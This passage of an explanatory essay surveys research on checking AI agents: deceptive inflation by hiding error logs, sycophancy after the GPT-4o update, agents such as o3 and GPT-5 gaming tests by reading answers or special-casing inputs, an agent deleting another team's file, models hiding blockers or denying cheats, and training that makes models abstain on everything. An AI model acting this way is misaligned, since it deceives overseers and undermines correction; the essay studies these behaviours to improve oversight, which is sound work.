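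A small model trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight instead lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model itself simulated the outcomes, so the method does not seem to need a much stronger simulator.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Participants rated the service after their decision and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

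| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. However, participants shopped for only about five minutes, with an assigned requirement, and none of them had to use a bad television afterwards. The study therefore supports telling evaluators about consequences, but it is weaker evidence about consequences that take months to appear.

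A hindsight check can also miss a failure when the customer never learns about a better option. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, preferably a cheap one. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but never learned about the cheaper model, so the check recorded a success.

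### When the evaluator cannot see the failure

Waiting does not help an evaluator who never sees what went wrong. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with an assistant that installs software. The evaluator reads only a log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it.

Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −8, because nobody knows there is something to repair. On average, showing errors is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and hiding them is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1.

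When the log contains no message, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried to install the software, which is worth 0. An empty log therefore looks worth −0.8, and hiding errors looks worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.6. Since that is more than 3, training on the evaluator's judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors. The incentive disappears only if the evaluator thinks an empty log has at least a 50% chance of hiding a failure.

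Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, so it looks better than that policy. In the example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 3.6. They also define **overjustification**, in which an agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its results. Their example is a PhD student who spends an hour going through last week's work with an advisor, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have gone to planning.

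At least one of these must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not really best, and the policy that is really best does not look best. Let J be a policy's true value, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Its apparent value is then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻, the apparent value minus the true value, must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the evaluator always sees the same thing in the same situation.

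Developers can do better if they model what the evaluator couldn't see. Doing so led to the best policy in three of four small tests, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four. But in the installation example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. More comparisons therefore can't show how much the user objects to the suppression, just as more judges' scores can't reveal an error the judges share.

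The support agent could create the same problem by telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment has failed. An auditor who reads only the conversation can't see the failure any more than the judge model can, so the auditor needs the payment record. The agent's own closing note can't replace that record. Lang and colleagues leave out cases in which an AI reports on its own results, and their example is a system that assures a client that their assets are growing when they are not.

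### Does training on approval make people worse judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers about the stories that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

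Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's training setup. The reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The model being trained saw only a short part of it, which lacked enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The model could therefore still learn to sound right, though it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimizing for approval can create an incentive to mislead.

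The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They may be more relevant to a judge that scores support replies without seeing the customer's account, because it similarly lacks evidence. Even then, accuracy doesn't always fall as reward rises. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the stories again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell.

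Two newer studies suggest that a customer who has just talked to an agreeable agent is a poor judge of whether it was right. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 504 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Of those who talked with a default GPT model, 5.9% succeeded, compared with 29.5% of those who received random examples. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners worked on problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and did not notice where the more sycophantic one had led them to rely on it too much. One participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot low on reliability because it had contradicted their mistaken theory. Neither study compared the same model before and after training on approval.

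### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

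Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test indicated that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

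The A/B test checked the update on real users, but its measures included the same kind of thumbs ratings that the update had used as a reward. A test with more users would probably have supported the update with greater confidence. The testers' impressions were vague and came from few people, but they were more independent of the reward.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing phase for users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

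*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar conclusion about thumbs ratings for another chatbot. Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Models that predicted these ratings therefore favored long answers over questions and reproduced the bias toward flattery. The developers still used the ratings as an additional score for ranking candidate replies.

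### Whose wishes count when the agent can change them?

Measuring long-term satisfaction reveals consequences that a thumbs-up misses, but it also gives an agent more time to change what satisfies people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes this problem using models in which how a person evaluates events can change.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob rates being shown one at −100 before he becomes a believer and +100 afterward. Suppose that doing nothing counts as 0 and that there are three steps. If Bob rates each step as it happens, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher than doing nothing. If he rates all the steps at the end, the total is +300, and converting him scores higher even when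 there is only one step. By his original standards, the total for all three steps is −300.

A late check that measures only whether people are satisfied resembles the version in which Bob rates everything at the end. Carroll and colleagues describe that version as "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier views no longer count.

Using people's original wishes has problems too. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. She may have given in to temptation, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons. A man who dreams of becoming a poet may hate the life once he has it, but an assistant that serves his original dream would keep encouraging him.

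Shortening the period that an agent optimizes over doesn't reliably remove the incentive either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and an agent that optimizes over a short period doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose wishes should count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious one requires every possible version of the person to rate the system's behavior at least as highly as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the only option. They also point out that a change most people would welcome could have the same numbers. Deciding which influence is legitimate therefore requires a value judgment, which more data about satisfaction can't replace.

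The support company can avoid much of this difficulty by asking customers at the start what would count as solving their problem, then checking a week later whether that has happened. Few people's wishes about a billing error will legitimately change in that time. For a health coach or a companion chatbot that talks to someone for years, the original wishes could become outdated, and the overseers would have to decide which changes to accept.

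### What makes a check hard to fool

**The check should be separate from the reward's data.** Using a different judge is not enough. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a model to satisfy three AI judges at once raised the share of its wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 73%. For a judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%, while the model's accuracy stayed the same. AI judges also tend to reject the same right answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that most other judges also rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers that a given judge rejected.

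Changing the judge's procedure helped more than using a new judge. In a test on 128 questions, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before evaluating the model's accepted only 1.2% of the model's wrong answers. Similarly, an auditor of support tickets could work out from the account what should have happened before reading the agent's reply. This is harder when a ticket has no single right answer.

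An outcome check should come late enough to show the action's consequences, so the right delay depends on the action. The company can check a password reset within minutes and a refund within days, but a change of plan may need a year. When consequences are slow to appear, the company can limit what the agent may do alone in the meantime.

**The agent should be able to influence the result only by doing the task well.** Outcomes that consist of people's beliefs are especially vulnerable to manipulation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded for how far they shifted a listener's belief. This reward encouraged deception even though the shift was a real outcome of the conversation. With a stubborn listener, one model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86, but the model also fabricated more claims and used more coercive language.

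An agent may also be able to influence the records used to check its work. If it can mark a refund as paid, the company should confirm the payment with the bank. If the company counts customers who write again, the agent could lower that number by convincing customers that nothing more can be done.

**The check should be practical to repeat many times.** Comparing two versions takes many human judgments when the difference between them is small, just as an audit takes many checks when the margin is narrow. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) finds that most comparisons in large preference datasets involve small margins, and that evaluators usually collect far too few judgments. If a test finds no difference, it may only have been too small.

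These requirements often conflict, as they do for the checks available to the support company:

| Check | Shows consequences | Agent's influence | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up after the chat | Hardly | High | Very low |
| Customer survey after a week | Some | Moderate | Low |
| Repeat contact within a week | Some | Moderate | Very low |
| Bank's record of a refund | Yes, for refunds | Very low | Low |
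| Expert review of the account after a year | Most | Low | High |

The company could check every refund against the bank's records, count repeat contacts for all tickets, and have experts review a small random sample. If the repeat-contact rate falls while the expert reviews get worse, the rate has probably stopped tracking what customers need.

Any of these checks can lose its independence if the company trains the agent on the results. Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings were a better training reward than immediate ratings, but the chatbot that concealed the cheaper dishwasher had been trained on them. A company that trains on repeat contacts therefore needs another check whose results never enter training. It also has to avoid releasing only the versions that score well on that check, since repeated selection would gradually favor versions that exploit the check's errors.

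## Do AI agents stop when the score conflicts with the instruction?

The agent in CoinRun ran past the coin because its network seems never to have learned to recognize coins. A language-model agent can more easily detect when its score rewards something other than what its overseers want. It can read the instruction, and often the tests that will score its work, and it can usually explain how the two differ. If it acted on that information, it would stop and report the conflict before any audit found it.

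Most studies of this question use programming tasks with a visible score. The model is not being trained during these studies, so a high score brings it no reward. If it cheats anyway, it probably does so because its training rewarded cheating or something close to it.

### An agent that disavows its own plan

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes tests of OpenAI's o3 and other models on software development and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer it had already computed. o3 wrote a program that found that answer in the running scoring code and returned it, which made the program appear correct. The program also switched off the synchronization that the timer relied on, which made it appear almost infinitely fast.

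METR then asked o3 whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. So o3 could identify the plan as cheating, at least when asked. But METR asked only after o3 had produced the plan, and the question itself drew attention to the user's intention. A model could answer such a question correctly and still not check its plan against the user's intention while it works.

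METR tested whether adding to a task's instructions would keep o3 from planning to cheat. It tried four different additions, with 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still contained such a plan. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the story about the scientists was contrived and that o3 may have recognized this.

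METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the entire scoring function there, or because those tasks were harder.

These counts are probably too low. METR compared two ways of finding cheats in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores turned up three cheats, and having another language model read the transcripts turned up four, including two of those three. If the two methods miss cheats independently, the expected total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five they found together. If both miss the same subtle cheats, the total is higher.

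Some cases were hard to classify. On some tasks, o3 consistently described its shortcut as what the user wanted. In another case, it tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted this as cheating.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of this doubt by building tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. It adapted tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large programs. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written task description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result is wrong. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a new one requires a different result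 for the same input.

The researchers told agents to follow the task description over the tests, so the pass rate measures how often they cheated. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that either the original fix or the unfixed program could pass. Agents could read and edit the test files, although the instructions forbade editing them. They had up to ten attempts and learned after each one which tests had failed.

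GPT-5, the strongest model in the study and now several generations old, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the one-off puzzles from LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9%. Simple edits to the test file made up more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods that obeyed the ban on editing tests but defeated its purpose. They wrote programs that recognized the test's input and returned the expected output, that counted how often the test had called them and changed the answer accordingly, or that returned an object that counts as equal to everything.

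Some of the 22-point gap between 76% and 54% may come from agents that made an honest mistake about whether the description or the test was wrong. An agent that meets one odd expected value could take it for an exception that the description left out, but it cannot explain away two tests that demand different results for the same input. The gap may also arise because conflicting tests are harder to pass by cheating.

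### What wording and an exit can change

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles. The loosest told the agent to follow the description and pass all tests, which is impossible here. The next dropped the demand to pass. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles with either prompt, so the explicit demand does not explain their cheating. The strictest prompt told the agent to look for faulty tests and, if it found any, to stop and explain the fault instead of shaping the code to pass. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Performance on the original, solvable puzzles did not differ statistically significantly between prompts.

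On SWE-bench, the wording of the prompt mattered much less. The strict prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short puzzles, but with a version of it GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of these more realistic tasks. A looser prompt raised that only to 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% with the strict prompt and 55% with the looser one. A company that uses simple tickets to test whether its support agent stops as instructed would therefore learn little about what the agent does on complicated ones.

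Stopping was also awkward in this set-up. An agent that explained why a test was wrong still had to use its remaining turns and kept receiving reports of failed tests. The researchers therefore gave agents a code word that flagged the task for a human and ended the run at once. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The strict prompt had already told all of them to stop, so the improvement seems to come from having a definite way to do it.

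Agents sometimes take an exit on tasks they could have finished. Zhong and colleagues describe this loss as relatively small, but whether the exit is worth offering depends on how common faulty tests are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks have a faulty test and that the exit leads an agent to flag 3% of the sound tasks (an invented figure). At the earlier prices of $20 for an error and $5 for a question, reducing the cheating rate from 54% to 9% prevents about 22 cheats and saves $450. The agent flags about 28 sound tasks, and if it also flags all 50 faulty ones, the questions cost about $390. With only 20 faulty tasks in 1,000, the exit would save $180 and could cost about $250. But a cheat also conceals the faulty test, so $20 may be far too low an estimate of what it costs.

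Restricting access to the tests is an alternative. Hiding them reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Agents could still write programs that special-case the test's input.

A second model used to catch the remaining cheats would probably miss many of them. Language models that monitored the agents' work detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

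### Cheating outside programming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for similar behavior in eight settings, five of which involve no programming. The paper uses "specification gaming" to mean an unintended action that scores well.

In one setting, a customer-service agent should end every conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The measure is how much more often the agent leaves out the link with belligerent customers than with friendly ones. Such omissions could skew the company's customer survey. Suppose 80 friendly customers would give an average rating of 4.5 and 20 angry ones an average of 1.5, so the true average is 3.9. If the agent withholds the link from half of the angry customers, the average rises to about 4.2 with no change in the service. The agent might also omit the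 link out of tact, though, since a human clerk may hesitate to ask a furious customer for a rating.

Tact can't explain the behavior in the data-entry setting. The agent has to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarize was missing, read the scoring code, and made up a summary.

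All the leading models in the study gamed the specification in at least some runs in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, had the lowest. To find the source of the behavior, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of specification gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. It rose about fourfold in the programming settings and by 43% elsewhere, which is consistent with the training's focus on mathematics and programming. Part of the increase reflects greater skill rather than a greater inclination to cheat, because some of the models could not get far enough in the complicated settings to cheat before this training.

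All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed the score more often at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, although the error bars overlapped for three of them.

The effects were again uneven when the prompt told agents to skip tasks they couldn't do. In the data-entry setting, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. The instruction worked less well in the programming settings. Averaged over the three settings with impossible tasks, it helped OpenAI's and xAI's models a lot and the others not at all. Forbidding the specific exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but the researchers point out that real overseers rarely know in advance which exploit to forbid.

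### Agents at the end of 2026

The latest models cheat less in some tests, but their rates vary widely. The security startup Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks and publishes the share of runs in which they cheat. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

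| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little. The figures also don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra has improved on GPT-5's 54%, because Gray Swan used different tasks and a broader definition of cheating, which includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

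An agent can avoid cheating and still fail to tell anyone that it got stuck. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Deferral depends on agents reporting such obstacles, yet the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table did so less often than its predecessor in these tests. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduce the omissions.

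Results are worse on cybersecurity tasks, perhaps because these tasks reward breaking in by unexpected routes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. With the ordinary prompt, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's infrastructure. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the infrastructure.

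Overseers also cannot count on models to be as frank as METR found o3 to be. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Agents that work in teams can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with over 20,000 agents, in which agents were told that the system would accept work that passed the visible tests. A third cheated before they had seen any teammate's work, as did 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of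 agents that had seen only an empty record. If a support agent learns to close tickets without solving them and other agents can see its notes, the company may have to remove the notes as well as block its replies.

### Planting beliefs about the grader

These cheating rates don't show why a model cheats. It may cheat to get a grader's approval, or because it infers that the user would want the tests to pass. Højmark and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with an experiment in which an o3 checkpoint broke or kept a promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

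They planted the beliefs through invented documents because a capable model that saw the grader's preference stated in the prompt might recognize a test and act on its guess about what the testers wanted. The documents, which included news articles, memos and academic papers, described only what people and graders prefer, never how an AI behaves, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

In early trials, the researchers planted one preference at a time, and the results were impossible to interpret. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it to please the grader, or because it inferred that users must like the style too. The researchers therefore gave the grader and users opposite preferences, and swapped them between the two copies of the model. If R is the share of programs in style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

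$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users want } f)$$

where logit R is the logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The promise-breaking results give a sense of the scale. In the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when the grader rewarded finishing the task as when it rewarded honesty, a difference of 4.2. In the early checkpoint, they were about twice as high, a difference of 0.7.

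For the main measurement, the researchers chose matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither choice is better. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and invented European laws as a control. Before using the method on o3, they tested it on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and the leadership, respectively. The method usually identified the right authority, but it was less reliable for the user-pleasing model.

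The researchers then tested four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. When two authorities other than the grader conflicted, the result hardly changed over training, so later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. Of the four tests they examined most closely, two showed a clear increase and the other two were uncertain. The dishonesty result also replicated in a second task, where the model had to falsify a report to avoid bad consequences.

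This evidence all comes from one training run, and mostly from short tasks. It also doesn't always show the model choosing between conflicting preferences. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but did not recall that the leadership preferred the opposite. If it was thinking only of the grader, it did not knowingly override the leadership. Failing to consider the leadership's wishes would still be a problem for the model's overseers, but a different one.

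### Misreading or reward-seeking?

Some of the cheating comes from ambiguous instructions. Programmers sometimes want code that passes a test that conflicts with the description, because the test may be newer. o3 defended some of its shortcuts when METR asked about them. The best evidence that models misread what the user wants is that one paragraph of clearer instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from above 85% to 1%.

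But a stricter prompt gives an agent clearer information about what its overseers want and a hint about what they will check. An agent trying only to score well would also stop cheating if it concluded that the grader now gave credit for stopping. So if cheating falls after the wording changes, we still can't tell whether the agent was trying to follow instructions or only to score well. An agent's denials don't settle the question either, because it may be hiding the cheating or may sincerely believe that its shortcut was allowed.

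The cases where the agent cheated even though its overseers' wishes were plain are more telling. o3 kept planning to cheat after METR had told it not to. Vaid's agents copied cheats labelled "rejected", although some may have copied whatever was in front of them without considering the label. Højmark and colleagues' comparison is the strongest evidence, because it keeps the task fixed and changes only the model's beliefs. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it evidently understood what keeping the promise required.

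Some cheating may involve neither a misreading nor any thought of a grader. An agent that training has rewarded for making tests pass may go on making them pass out of habit, as Turner's account of reward would predict. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that another group had trained to cheat by editing test files. On one coding preference, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to cheat, and only one had come to depend strongly on what it believed about graders. (The planted documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may mean little to Kimi, a model from another company.)

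Whether an agent uses an exit depends on why it put the score ahead of the instruction. An agent that had misread its instructions will use the exit once it understands them. An agent that cheats out of habit may take an easy exit in familiar tasks but cheat again in complicated ones, much as GPT-5 did on SWE-bench. A reward-seeking agent will use the exit where it expects credit for doing so. If the support company's agent seeks reward and believes that the company counts closed tickets and never reads flagged ones, it has a reason to close the ticket, whatever its instructions say about stopping.

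## How can deferral be trained?

If agents stop only where they expect credit for stopping, developers could give them that credit. Ordinary training gives none. When a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so a guess can only help. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, change this by making errors worse than silence. A correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error earns −L. An agent that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)L from answering, which is above 0 only if

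$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, about 91% for L = 10 and 99% for L = 100. This is the earlier rule for weighing errors against questions, on a different scale. Suppose a correct plan change scores 1 and a question scores 0, so asking loses 1 point. An error four times as bad loses 4 points and scores −3, and L = 3 gives the same 75% threshold as before.

### Telling a model the penalty

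Training might be unnecessary if models could act on a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this with 11 leading models of the time on grade-school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They varied the stated penalty for an error from 1 to 100, allowed the models to abstain, and asked them to maximize their expected score.

The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. With a 10% error rate and a penalty of L = 100 for each wrong answer, the average score is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, compared with 0 for a model that refuses every question.

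DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success with stating costs and with fine-tuning models on cost calculations, but their prompts included an accuracy figure. Here the models had to estimate their own chance of being right.

### Training with the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with the three-way reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each penalty L. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell to a few percent or less. These copies abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

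On competition mathematics, a larger model got 11.4% of problems wrong without a penalty and 6.25% wrong with L = 1, while its share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point. With L = 10, it got 2.75% wrong, but it abstained on 34% of problems and its share of correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. That reduction in errors is worth the lost correct answers if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but not otherwise.

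A company whose costs change would need a new model. When the researchers instead trained a single model and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

When a model abstains, the question can also go to another model or back to the same one. Retrying the L = 1 puzzle model whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in all, raised its correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but also raised its errors from 3% to 7%. Answers it gave after first abstaining were right about 79% of the time, compared with about 96% for its immediate answers. A support company that kept rerunning its agent until it stopped deferring would lose some of the protection against wrong answers that it had trained for.

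### Abstaining always or never

With L = 20, the puzzle model abstained on everything. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar jump in abstention when they fixed the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error and varied the reward r for abstaining. Under these rewards, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's chance of being correct is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows how often two small models abstained on multiple-choice medical questions after training.

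| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite (2B) abstained | Qwen3 (4B) abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough. Granite's refusal to answer any question at r = 0.3 wasn't clearly a mistake. It scored an average of 0.30 points by refusing, and giving the few answers it still gave at r = 0 would have raised that to only about 0.32. A model that can correctly answer less than half of the questions has little to gain from trying when the threshold for answering is 65%.

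On open-ended mathematics, the same model never learned to abstain. Before training, it said "I don't know" to about 0.03% of problems. Training compared eight attempts at each problem, so only about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After that, it abstained on 39% of problems and answered 26% incorrectly, compared with 34% without the fine-tuning. But its correct answers fell from 66% to 35%, so it had mostly learned to withhold correct answers.

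### Why a model can fall silent

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how training can silence a model even on questions it knows. Let a be the probability that the model answers, controlled by a number v through a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Let m = p − (1 − p)L be the expected reward for answering. Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty for departing from the original model's behavior, with strength β. If v₀ is the original value of v, training pushes v by

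$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The reward contributes m, and the anchor pulls v back toward v₀. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that hardly ever answers therefore gets almost no signal to answer more often and almost no pull back toward v₀.

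This does harm mainly because the model uses the same parameters to decide about every question. If it decided about each one separately, questions worth answering would have a positive m from the start. Suppose L = 3 and the support agent gets half of its tickets right 95% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Answering is worth 0.8 on the first half and −1.8 on the second, or −0.5 on average. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to answer any ticket, and it stops answering the easy ones along with the hard ones. Its average reward rises from −0.5 to nearly 0, so training appears to be working, even though answering only the easy tickets would earn 0.4.

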